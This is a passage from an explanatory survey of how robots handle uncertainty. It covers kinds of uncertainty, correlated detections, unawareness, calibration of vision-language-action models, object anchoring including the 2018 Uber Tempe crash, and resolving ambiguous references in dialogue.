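However, the same uncertainty can count as chance under one model and as missing knowledge under another. A coin toss normally counts as chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. For a robot with only a camera, whether an opaque mug contains coffee is a matter of chance, but a robot that can weigh the mug can find out.

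*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is neither aleatoric (due to chance) nor epistemic as people usually define those terms. In a kitchen version of its construction, all the mugs come from one batch, which is equally likely to be microwave-safe or not, and the only sign is a stamp on the underside. A robot whose camera sees the mugs only from above has log 2, or one bit, of uncertainty about the batch. Training on a million more photographs from above doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so it isn't epistemic by the usual definition, and it isn't due to chance either, because the batch is already either safe or unsafe. Turning over a single mug removes it completely. Whether an uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which observations the agent can make, and a robot with an arm can make more of them than a program with a fixed set of photographs.

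The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. *Position* (2025) cites results in which measures of chance and measures of lack of knowledge did about equally well, both at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement among human labellers. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces part of the confusion to researchers who use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities.

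### One detection, then another

Suppose the cupboard has a glass door, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the mug is inside. Its mug detector has a hit rate of 0.9, which means that it fires 90% of the time when a mug is there. Its false alarm rate is 0.1. The robot looks through the glass and the detector fires. By Bayes' rule,

P(mug | detection) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

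Odds are easier to work with when detections repeat. The odds start at 1 to 4, and each independent detection multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, which is 9. One detection raises them to 9 to 4, a probability of about 0.69. A second raises them to 81 to 4, a probability of about 0.95.

If the robot hasn't moved, though, the second detection is not independent of the first. If a reflection in the glass looks like a mug from where the robot is standing and sets off the detector once, it will probably do so again in the next frame. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, expect a stationary robot facing a still scene to learn nothing new after a handful of images. Two detections are independent only if we hold fixed both the object and the rest of the scene, including any reflections, but the robot doesn't know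 the rest of the scene.

The update for the second detection, d₂, therefore has to take account of the first, d₁:

P(mug | d₁, d₂) = P(d₂ | mug, d₁) × P(mug | d₁) / P(d₂ | d₁)

If the second frame always repeats the first, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.69. Suppose that half the time it repeats the first, and otherwise it is independent. After one detection, the chance of another is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 with a mug in the cupboard and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 without one. The odds grow by a factor of 1.7, and the probability rises to about 0.80. A robot that treats the frames as independent reports 0.95, which is overconfident, and the error gets worse with every frame. Ten detections treated as independent would put the odds at about 870 million to one, and an ordinary video camera records ten frames in a third of a second.

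Velez and colleagues built a robot that learned how strongly detections from different positions were correlated. It then weighed the information it could expect from a new viewpoint against the travel needed to reach it. The robot detected doors and signs inside buildings significantly better than alternative methods did, both in simulation and in real trials. In the kitchen, a step to the left might be enough, because the reflection would shift across the glass while a real mug would stay where it was.

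### What the calculation takes for granted

Somebody measured the detector's hit rate of 0.9 by deciding which objects in a test set were mugs, then counting how often the detector fired at them. If they had counted handleless beakers as mugs, the hit rate might have been different, and the 0.69 would have been the probability of a different claim. Like any belief state, the formula takes the meaning of "mug" as given.

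The formula also needs a complete list of hypotheses. Suppose the robot gives the mug a probability of 0.5 of being on the counter, 0.3 of being in the dishwasher and 0.2 of being in the cupboard. It looks once in each place, from a good angle, and the detector never fires. If the mug is in one of these places, the detector must have missed it once (probability 0.1) and correctly not fired twice (0.9 × 0.9). The result therefore has the same probability, 0.081, under all three hypotheses. Multiplying the three original probabilities by 0.081 and rescaling them to add up to one leaves them unchanged, even though the robot has searched every place on its list without finding the mug.

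In fact the mug is in the garden. If the robot had considered that hypothesis, the probability of three silences under it would be 0.9³ = 0.729, which is nine times as high. If the robot had started with 0.1 for the garden and divided the remaining 0.9 among the other places in the same proportions, it would now give the garden 0.5. But Bayes' rule only multiplies and rescales the probabilities an agent already has, so no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero or isn't on the list.

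Adding "somewhere else" to the list partly solves the problem, because the detector should not fire in any of the three places if the mug is anywhere else. But it doesn't give the robot anywhere to look. A catch-all is even less useful for identifying an object, because the probability that the detector fires at "something else" depends on whether that object is, say, a candle or a plate.

### Adding what was missing

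Philosophers and economists call this condition unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe Bayesian learning as conservative, because it leaves alone any belief that the new information doesn't affect. They ask whether the same principle can cover possibilities the agent had never considered. One answer is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule, an agent whose beliefs change from π₀ to π₁ as its awareness grows should satisfy

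π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

for all events E and F of which it was already aware. If someone mentions the garden and the robot gives it 0.1, the counter, dishwasher and cupboard drop to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The rule doesn't say why the garden should get 0.1 and not 0.6.

It isn't always clear which ratios to keep, either. Suppose the robot gives even odds to the owner having the mug and the guest having it, then discovers that there may be two guests. The even odds can stand if "the guest" meant the one it knew about, but they should probably shift towards guests if it meant "a guest". In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani by having the agent first revise its set of possibilities and then extend its probabilities to them. Schipper (2025) goes further and lets an agent drop its original probabilities altogether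 if it was slightly unsure of them. That seems right if the robot learns from the garden that it had misjudged how the household treats its mugs. According to *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), becoming aware of something can also leave an agent *more* uncertain, because it may not know how to interpret the new idea.

These rules apply once the new possibility has arrived. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) models how an agent might discover one. The agent doesn't know all the actions open to it, like someone new to a video game who presses the arrow keys without knowing that the game also responds to eye movements. A special "explore" action sometimes reveals a new one. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) explains that success depends on D(1, *t*), the probability that the *t*-th attempt finds the last undiscovered action, given that all earlier attempts failed. The chance of never finding it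 is the product of 1 − D(1, *t*) over all attempts. If D stays at 0.1, this product approaches zero. If D falls quickly enough, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product approaches one half, so the robot has an even chance of never finding the action, however long it explores.

In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), an expert's advice supplied the factors the agent was missing. The agent learned optimal behaviour in problems with about a million possible states. A kitchen robot would also have to learn to recognise a garden, because the word "garden" would be of little use to it until then.

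An agent might also suspect that its list is incomplete without being able to say what is missing. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) represents this by assigning each action a probability of producing a surprise and assigning a value to learning something unforeseeable. Such a robot could have a reason to open an unfamiliar door instead of checking the dishwasher again.

Keller and colleagues offer engineers a practical counterpart, a measure that compares the network's internal representation of the current scene with its representations of the training demonstrations. The score is near zero for a scene much like the demonstrations and near one for a scene unlike any of them. Engineers don't have to list in advance what might be new. Separate scores for the camera image and the instruction can indicate which is unfamiliar. But an unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily a difficult one, since a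 new tablecloth could raise the score without making the mug harder to lift.

### Is the robot itself unsure?

A probability can describe what the evidence supports without describing anyone's state of mind. In *Can machines be uncertain?*, Rosa (2026) describes someone who is completely sure that aliens exist, although their evidence leaves the question open. Someone else might doubt that they can learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that they can. Rosa calls the uncertainty left by the evidence "epistemic" and the agent's own uncertainty "subjective". Machine learning researchers use "epistemic" for lack of knowledge, so "evidential" is a clearer word for the first kind.

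Rosa doesn't require consciousness for subjective uncertainty. The main criterion is that a state has the effects that uncertainty normally has. For example, if a system stores a probability of 0.9 for a claim, it should give the claim's negation 0.1 and hesitate or hedge when a decision depends on whether the claim is true.

Suppose a network outputs a 0.7 probability that a red object on the counter is a mug. The network does nothing with this number, so on Rosa's account it isn't yet a state of uncertainty. Now suppose a controller treats any object that scores above 0.6 as a mug, and the robot pours coffee into it. Rosa discusses a similar case, with an output of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.8, and concludes that the system as a whole is not uncertain. But if the controller passes the 0.7 to a planner that has the robot look again before pouring, the number does count as uncertainty.

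Whether the evidence is conclusive is a separate question from whether the robot is unsure. If 30% of objects that look like this one are candles, the evidence is inconclusive for both robots, and the one that pours has jumped to a conclusion. If the handle is clearly visible and the network outputs 0.7 only because it was poorly trained, the evidence is conclusive, but the cautious robot is still unsure.

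One could say instead that the robot with the threshold is uncertain and ignores its own uncertainty. Rosa acknowledges that this fits the natural complaint about such a robot. But it requires a rule for when uncertainty in a part makes the whole system uncertain. If the camera network outputs 0.7 and a touch sensor then identifies the mug beyond doubt, the robot as a whole doesn't seem uncertain. A defender could answer that a part's uncertainty makes the robot uncertain unless another part resolves it, and that a threshold can't resolve it because it adds no evidence. This is reasonable, but it makes the robot's stance depend partly on its evidence, and Rosa wanted to keep the two separate.

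A single action is also weak evidence about the robot's state. Say that handling a mug correctly is worth 1 point, picking up a candle by mistake costs 0.5 and pouring coffee over it costs 5. With a probability of 0.7, the expected values are

- 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 for picking the object up;
- 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 for pouring.

A planner that uses the probability will pick the object up but won't pour, while the controller with the threshold will do both. To apply Rosa's criterion, we should therefore vary the stakes and check whether the robot's behaviour changes with them.

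Rosa also describes a kind of uncertainty that involves no probabilities. Maria, a student, can wonder which planet is the largest before she has learned the names of the other planets. Similarly, a robot could store "Where is the mug?" as an open question and count as uncertain about the mug's location, even though its list of possible locations does not include the garden.

### Does the number match the success rate?

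A state can have all the right effects and still be the wrong number. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call a robot's confidence C calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | C = *c*) = *c* for every *c*,

where Y = 1 means that the robot completes the task. Of all the attempts on which it reports 0.7, it should complete 70%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers group attempts by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps. Zero is perfect.

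Zollo and Zemel tested four vision-language-action models in a simulator, in 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 attempts per task set. They estimated a model's confidence in the whole task by averaging the probabilities it gave to its chosen movements. Although nobody had trained the models to predict success, these estimates were fairly well calibrated in several settings. In the six combinations they first tracked over time, calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. A robot that has already knocked over a bottle may still assign a high probability to its next movement. Averaging confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut the calibration error by up to about 40%, which suggests that some of the original confidence depended on the wording.

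A low error doesn't guarantee a useful confidence estimate. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of estimating confidence for a model that succeeded on about 91% of its simulated attempts. The last column of the table gives the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen failed attempt as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Calibration error | Picks out failures |
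|---|---|---|
| Always report the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.500 |
| Simple classifier trained on successes and failures | 0.056 | 0.731 |
| Distance from successful examples (DeepSVDD) | 0.057 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.876 |

The best-calibrated method can't distinguish a failed attempt from a successful one. On 151 attempts with a physical arm, VLAConf's average calibration error was about 0.10. Its error was highest, at 0.16, on towel folding, which the robot failed half the time.

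In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) measured the same ability to pick out failures in OpenVLA, a widely used open model. The model's confidence scored 0.45, no better than guessing. Training the model on its successes and failures raised the score to 0.74, but its average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A simple classifier that read the original network's internal states scored 0.64 without changing the robot's behaviour. So the network seems to have contained some information about coming failures that its confidence didn't reflect.

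Models that answer questions about images can state their confidence in words. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to rate its confidence in its reading of the image and in its reasoning separately. Its average calibration error over 13 benchmarks fell from 0.42 to 0.10. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the trained model by replacing its description of an image with a different one. Its confidence hardly changed in 82 to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% before the training. Hiding part of its reasoning lowered its confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised its confidence again. Its confidence also did not reliably fall after it wrote "wait" or "let me recheck".

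Yang and colleagues point out that a model could have low calibration error just by learning how often it is right on questions of each difficulty. A robot with this kind of confidence might hesitate as often as it should, but over the wrong mugs. Rosa's criterion mainly concerns what a state of uncertainty causes, and these results are a reason to consider what causes the state as well. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines the 20% of a model's answers that depend least on the image. For most of the models tested on HallusionBench, which includes questions about reading figures, 25 to 30% of these answers were both wrong and more confident than the model's typical answer.

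Calibration also holds only for conditions like those of the test. Zollo and Zemel used models that developers had already tuned to the simulated tasks. If 70% of the red cylinders in the test kitchens are mugs, a detector that gives every red cylinder a 0.7 probability of being a mug is perfectly calibrated there. But it will still output 0.7 in a house where someone collects red candles and only 10% of the red cylinders are mugs.

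## How does a robot keep a symbol attached to the same object?

A robot can be sure that the red cylinder on the counter is a mug without knowing whether it is the same mug it saw yesterday. This matters when the robot has learned something about the mug that its camera can't show, for example that the coffee in it is hot or that it belongs to a guest. The robot stores such facts under the symbol `mug-1`, and they are useful only while `mug-1` stays attached to the right mug.

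Roboticists call this task anchoring. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, defined it as linking each symbol to the percepts of one physical object and keeping that link over time. Any robot that combines symbols with sensors has to do this somehow, but they found no systematic study of it as a problem in its own right.

### What an anchor contains

Coradeschi and Loutfi set out the parts of the definition:

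- a symbol system, with names for individual objects, such as `mug-1`, and predicates, such as "red";
- a perceptual system, which produces percepts and measures their attributes, such as hue and width;
- the rule that ties a predicate such as "red" to a range of hues, called the predicate grounding relation;
- an anchor for each object, which joins its symbol to its percepts over time.

Formally, an anchor is a function α of time. At each moment *t*, α(*t*) holds a symbol, a percept and a signature, which is the robot's best estimate of the object's observable properties.

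In the kitchen, α(*t*) might hold the symbol `mug-1`, a percept (region 14 of the current image), and a signature with the mug's colour, width and position beside the sink. In the next frame the mug may be region 9, so the robot replaces the percept but keeps the symbol. If someone blocks the camera, there is no percept, but the planner can still use the signature.

Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a robot that patrolled a corridor with a camera and an electronic nose. It drove up to each rubbish bin, sampled the smell and stored it in the bin's anchor. The camera kept producing new percepts of the bin, while the smell stayed in the anchor until the next inspection. Each anchor also had a "life" value, which fell whenever the robot failed to see the bin where it expected one. The robot deleted the anchor when this value reached zero. Coradeschi and Loutfi call this a simple solution to a conceptually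 unclear problem, since the robot may fail to see a bin because it has gone for good or because the camera missed it.

### Find, track and reacquire

An anchoring system has three basic functions. *Have another look* (Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues) illustrates them with a rescue robot that looks for overheated gas bottles in a burnt building. Suppose the planner tells the robot to go near `b1`, which the planner describes as a tall green gas bottle.

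1. Find compares the description with the current percepts. One region of the image fits, so the robot creates an anchor that joins `b1` to that region and records the bottle's position.
2. Track updates the position from each new image as the robot drives towards the bottle.
3. Reacquire takes over after an interruption. If a pillar hides the bottle for a few seconds, the robot keeps the anchor, compares it with the new percepts when the bottle comes back into view, and updates it.

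Find can sometimes accept any object that fits the description. If the instruction is to approach "a green gas bottle", for example, any green gas bottle will do. Reacquire must pick out the same bottle the robot had before. Broxvall and colleagues use the number of matching percepts to determine what the robot should do in each case. They call a match partial if everything the robot has observed fits the description but it has not yet observed something the description includes, such as a mark that may be on the far side.

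| Matching percepts | Any such object will do | It must be one particular object |
|---|---|---|
| None | Search elsewhere | Search elsewhere |
| Only partial matches | Look for the missing property | Look for the missing property |
| One complete match | Use it | Use it |
| One complete, some partial | Use the complete match | Use the complete match, or check the others first |
| Several complete matches | Pick one | Get a more precise description |

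The bottom right-hand case is the hardest. Each candidate already has every property in the description, so looking again won't help.

Broxvall and colleagues tested these responses on a mobile robot. In one trial, it anchored `b1` to a bottle with a mark on it, drove out into a corridor and came back. By then its position estimate had drifted so far that it couldn't tell by location which of two bottles was `b1`, and it couldn't see the mark from the door. It planned a tour of both bottles, found the mark and reacquired the right one. In another trial, the two bottles were identical. The robot corrected its position estimate and then told the bottles apart by their locations, which works only if nobody has moved them.

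### Moved or replaced?

Suppose `mug-1` is beside the sink when the kitchen robot leaves the room for an hour. When the robot returns, the only mug on the counter looks exactly like `mug-1` but is 30 cm from the old position.

From what it knows of the household, the robot had given a probability of 0.10 to someone moving the mug to about that place, and 0.02 to someone taking it away and putting an identical one there. The remaining 0.88 covers outcomes that the image rules out, mainly that nobody touched the mug. If the mugs really are identical, the image has the same probability, L, under both remaining hypotheses. Bayes' rule gives

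P(moved | image) = 0.10 × L / (0.10 × L + 0.02 × L) = 0.10 / 0.12 ≈ 0.83

L cancels out, so the odds are five to one both before and after the robot compares the mugs, and a sharper camera would not change them. The robot concludes that this is the same mug entirely from its background knowledge about people and mugs. In a canteen where staff clear the tables every hour, the probability might be 0.02 that the mug was moved and 0.30 that it was replaced. The same image would then leave only a 0.06 probability that this is the old mug.

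If the robot had stayed to watch, it could have kept track of `mug-1` with a visual index, which follows an object as it moves. Otherwise it needs a property that differs between the mugs, such as a chip in the rim or the weight of the coffee. Whether it should look for one depends on the task. Either mug will do for serving tea, but a one-in-six chance of error is far too high if the owner dissolved medicine in `mug-1`.

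### Many detections at once

Robots in practice seldom do this calculation. In *Semantic Relational Object Tracking*, Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues (2019) compare each newly detected object with each existing anchor and score the pair from 0 to 1 on each of category, colour, size, position and the time since the robot last saw the object. The position score is e^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between the old and new positions. With distances in metres, a mug 30 cm away scores about 0.74. The score is the same whether someone moved the mug or put a different one there, because it depends only on distance.

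Persson and colleagues trained a classifier to turn the five scores into a decision, using comparisons that a person had labelled "same object" or "different object". They collected 5,400 comparisons, including cases in which a second, identical object appeared beside the first. On the 1,620 comparisons set aside for testing, the best classifier agreed with the person 96.4% of the time. The system therefore learns the person's background assumptions from the labels, and assumptions learned in a home would probably be wrong in a canteen.

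Separate comparisons can also conflict. Two mugs on the counter may both match `mug-1`, although at most one of them can be it. The robot therefore has to match the whole set of detections to the whole set of remembered objects, a problem that engineers call data association. Suppose it remembers *n* objects and detects *m*. Each detection is either one of the remembered objects or a new one, and some remembered objects may be out of sight. If *k* of the detections are old objects, there are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose which objects they are, C(*m*, *k*) ways to choose the detections and *k*! ways to pair them up. The number of possible matchings is therefore

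Σ C(*n*, *k*) × C(*m*, *k*) × *k*!, summed over every *k* from 0 to the smaller of *n* and *m*.

Three objects and three detections give 1 + 9 + 18 + 6 = 34 possible matchings. Six of each give 13,327, and ten of each give about 235 million. The possibilities also multiply over time. Each of the 34 matchings leaves the robot with at least three remembered objects, so if the next image also contains three detections, there are at least 34 × 34 = 1,156 possible histories, and more if detections can be false alarms.

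Standard algorithms can quickly find the matching with the highest total score without listing every matching, and Persson and colleagues use a simpler winner-takes-all rule. But a robot that keeps only the best matching can't go back to the second best when later evidence supports it. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several possible histories of matchings and drops those that become improbable. Elfring and colleagues applied it to anchoring in 2013, but Persson and colleagues avoided it because the number of histories soon becomes unmanageable.

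### Objects out of sight

Persson and colleagues use probabilities mainly for objects that the robot can't see. They connected their anchoring system to a program that reasons with rules, for example that a hidden object moves with whatever is covering it. The program represents where the object might be as a set of sample positions. When a hand covered an apple and carried it across the table, the anchoring system by itself lost `apple-1` and created `apple-3` when the apple reappeared, but when connected to the program, it kept `apple-1`.

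However, the program passed only the average of its sample positions back to the anchoring system. If a ball is equally likely to be under cups at 0, 30 and 90 cm along the counter, the average is 40 cm, where there is no cup.

Zuidberg Dos Martires, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring*, removed this restriction by passing on all the samples. In a demonstration, a hand covered the camera while someone hid a ball under one of three larger objects, two mugs and a box. The system divided the probability of the ball's location among the three objects and tracked them as they moved around the table. When the ball reappeared, the system recognised it as `ball-1`. The system also learned from examples when one object is likely to be hiding another, and with one extra rule it could track a ball under a mug that was itself under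 a box.

The matching step is still not fully probabilistic. To decide whether a newly visible ball is `ball-1`, the system uses only the sampled position closest to it and ignores how many other samples are nearby. A hiding place with 5% of the probability therefore counts as much as one with 90%. The system also outputs only "same" or "new", so it discards the alternatives as soon as the ball is back in view. Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues acknowledge that full probabilistic anchoring would need a matching function that returns probabilities. With such a function, the system could store the mug on the counter as `mug-1` with a probability of 0.83, and the planner could schedule a closer look when a mistake would be serious.

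These were demonstrations on a few chosen scenes, so they don't indicate how often the method fails. In one of the earlier demonstrations, a hand picked up `ball-1` while hiding a second ball, and released the second ball first. The system correctly treated that ball as new, but only because the two balls looked different. With identical balls, it would probably have labelled the second one `ball-1`.

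### Correcting wrong anchors

A robot also needs a way to recover from anchoring mistakes, which are inevitable. In *Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture*, Mininger and Laird (2019) distinguish five kinds of error. An anchor may be false (there is no object), missing (there is an object but no anchor) or misidentified (a known object gets a new anchor). The software may also merge two objects into one anchor or split one object among several anchors.

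Their robot keeps two sets of anchors. The tracking software updates one set automatically, and the planner relies on the other, which changes only when the robot has a reason to change it. When the two disagree, the robot works out why, using general knowledge about objects:

- It waits one second before it accepts a new object, since most sensor noise doesn't last that long.
- If an object disappears behind another, it assumes that the object is still there.
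- If one anchor vanishes and a new one appears in more than half of the same space, with no conflicting properties, it treats them as the same object.
- If a new anchor appears inside a known object, it assumes that the software has split the object in two, unless the object is a container such as a refrigerator.

Mininger and Laird tested the method on a robot arm with six foam blocks. The task was to find a particular block, such as the heaviest, and put it on a goal area. The weights were simulated, and the robot could learn a block's weight only by placing it on a scale. If the robot lost track of a block, it had to weigh that block again. After a first request, the robot made five random moves and then received the same request again. A robot that had kept all its anchors needed only one move, and the researchers counted more than 30 moves as a failure.

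The experiment compared four versions of the robot, each with all the abilities of the one before. It also used four set-ups, which added stacked blocks, bins that the camera could view only one at a time, and blocks of the same colour that the software tended to merge.

| Version | Result, averaged over four runs |
|---|---|
| Uses the tracking software's anchors as they are | Failed in every set-up |
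| Also reports where it has put a block | Succeeded without stacking, but had great difficulty otherwise |
| Also remembers hidden objects | Completed every set-up, with more moves in the hardest two |
| Also repairs merged and split anchors | Did well in every set-up |

The first version failed even in the easiest set-up because the arm hid each block while moving it, and the block then reappeared somewhere else. Reporting where the arm had put the block was enough to fix that. Four runs per condition is a small sample, but the difference between failing everywhere and succeeding everywhere is unlikely to be due to chance. Because each version builds on the previous one, the experiment can't show how much each ability would help without the others. The corrections took little time, since the full version spent 331 milliseconds per arm movement on its anchors, compared with 410 for the most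 basic one.

The method slows down with more than about 10 to 15 objects, and it can't detect when the tracking software has swapped the identifiers of two objects. After two blocks are swapped this way, both sets of anchors still contain two blocks in the right places, so the robot has no mismatch to investigate. It would attach the weight of one block to the other. It also wouldn't notice if someone replaced a block with an identical one in the same position.

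### The Tempe collision

In March 2018, a car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after it could no longer use its record of where she had been. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system and was testing with a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

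At 9:58 p.m., a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was approaching at about 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. From 5.2 seconds before impact, the classifications came from its lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
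| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

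The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its category. The typical goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was to travel along the lane. Whenever the category changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. A single position gives no velocity, so the software usually predicted that the woman would stay where she was. If a category lasted long enough to provide a few new positions, the software combined these with the typical goal and predicted that she would move along the lane, but it never predicted that she would cross.

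In the anchoring framework, an object's category is part of the anchor's signature, an estimate that can change while the anchor and its history continue. A robot that first mistakes a mug for a bowl can correct the category and keep its record of where the object was. Uber's software kept tracking the woman until the crash, but whether it used her tracking history depended on how it currently classified her.

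Uber's system could have stopped the car in time if, 2.5 seconds before impact, it had predicted her path from the three seconds of positions it had already recorded. Going by the speeds the NTSB lists, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the system could brake. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. Whether the system would have stopped in time is less certain, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

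Uber's design also determined what the system did in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software delayed any braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It was then designed to brake hard only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Since it was too late for that, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

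The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the lost history, as the probable cause. It found that she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and little supervision of operators. Other factors it cited were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

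Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The built-in system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. This comparatively simple safeguard might have prevented her death even with the faulty predictions. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available during self-driving, put a second operator back in its test cars and changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it.

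## How can a robot work out which object a person means?

Even if the symbol `mug-1` refers to the same mug all day, the robot must still decide whether its owner means that mug by "the mug". People leave a lot unsaid and expect to sort out misunderstandings by talking. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation, but 11% of exchanges in which one party follows the other's instructions.

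### Too many candidates, none, or an unknown word

Ivanova and colleagues call an instruction ambiguous if at least one step of the plan leaves the robot a choice and a wrong choice could have undesirable consequences. "Pour the coffee into a mug" is ambiguous in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass one, but clear if there is only one mug. Earlier conversation can also show which object a person means. If the owner has just asked for the ceramic cup and then says "put the cup on the table", they almost certainly mean the ceramic one.

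A robot needs to ask when only the owner knows the answer, such as which mug they prefer, but common sense is enough to work out that bread goes in the toaster. Someone who asks for a salad would find it odd if the robot asked whether to wash the vegetables. Ivanova and colleagues accept obvious questions more readily when safety is at stake, such as which plate can go in the microwave.

Sometimes no object fits the phrase. If the owner asks for "the one red mug" and there are two, the phrase strictly speaking has no referent. Rubavičius (2025), in *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning*, treats this as a failure of reference, just as if there were no red mug. A robot that always picks the highest-scoring object would miss both problems.

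The robot may also not know the word a person uses. In *SECURE*, Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues (2024) tested Grounding DINO, a vision system that finds objects from a text description, on several pictures of apples. It found nothing when given "granny smith" and marked all the apples, whatever their variety, when given "granny smith apple". The system in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (2019) told the user that it hadn't heard a word before and asked about nearby objects to learn what it meant.

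### What "the one" and "both" add to a picture

An image classifier usually scores each object separately. Suppose it gives three objects on the counter probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 of being a red mug. With a cut-off of 0.5, it reports two red mugs. But if the owner asks for "the one red mug", there should be exactly one. If the three scores are independent, the possibilities are

- only the first: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288;
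- only the second: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.108;
- only the third: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.008.

Dividing each by their total, 0.404, gives 0.71, 0.27 and 0.02. If the owner had asked for "both red mugs", the same scores would give a probability of 0.91 that the mugs are the first two objects. Rubavicius and colleagues use a general version of this calculation. Their system considers every way the words could apply to the objects, discards those that make the sentence false, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

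These small words also make pointing more informative. Suppose there are three objects, and the words "red" and "mug" may each apply or not apply to each object, giving 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. If the owner points to one object and says "a red mug", either word may still apply or not apply to the other two, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16. If the owner says "the one red mug", neither of the others can be both red and a mug, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9. Rubavicius, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, in *Learning Neuro-symbolic Dialogue Strategies for Interactive Symbol Grounding*, give the example of a teacher who points to some fruit and says, "Here is every rambutan." The learner can then use all the other fruit in view as examples of what a rambutan isn't.

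A learner needs such negative examples because it can't assume that one label excludes another. A square is also a rectangle, and a magenta mug may also count as red.

But this inference is reliable only if the speaker knows what is in the scene. If the owner hasn't noticed a second red mug on the drying rack, the robot will conclude that one of the two isn't a red mug, and may learn the wrong concept. Rubavičius avoids this problem by assuming a teacher who knows the scene perfectly and makes no mistakes. In a real home, it would be safer for the robot to treat "the one" as strong evidence, but not proof, that there is only one.

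### Learning from "No"

In SECURE, a robot receives an instruction that contains an unfamiliar word. It can ask questions before it acts, and the user corrects its mistakes. The robot adds the word to its vocabulary and, if it has no other information, gives it a probability of 0.5 of applying to each object in view. Formal theories of unawareness leave open what this starting probability should be. Choosing 0.5 isn't neutral, because a robot that sees six apples and hears "granny smith" for the first time in effect expects three of them to be granny smiths.

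The robot then collects examples of objects the word applies to and objects it doesn't, and averages the visual features of each group. To decide whether the word applies to a new object, it checks which average the object resembles more. The robots in Steels's guessing game could make up their own words, but this one has to learn a word as its user already uses it.

A correction tells the robot more than its literal content. Suppose the instruction is "move every cube in front of a cylinder".

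| What the robot has just done | Correction | What the robot can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up an object | "No. This is a cylinder." | The object is a cylinder and not a cube |
| Put a cube in front of an object | "No. This is a sphere." | The second object is a sphere and not a cylinder |
| Announced that it had finished | "No. This is a cube." | The object is a cube and isn't yet in front of a cylinder |

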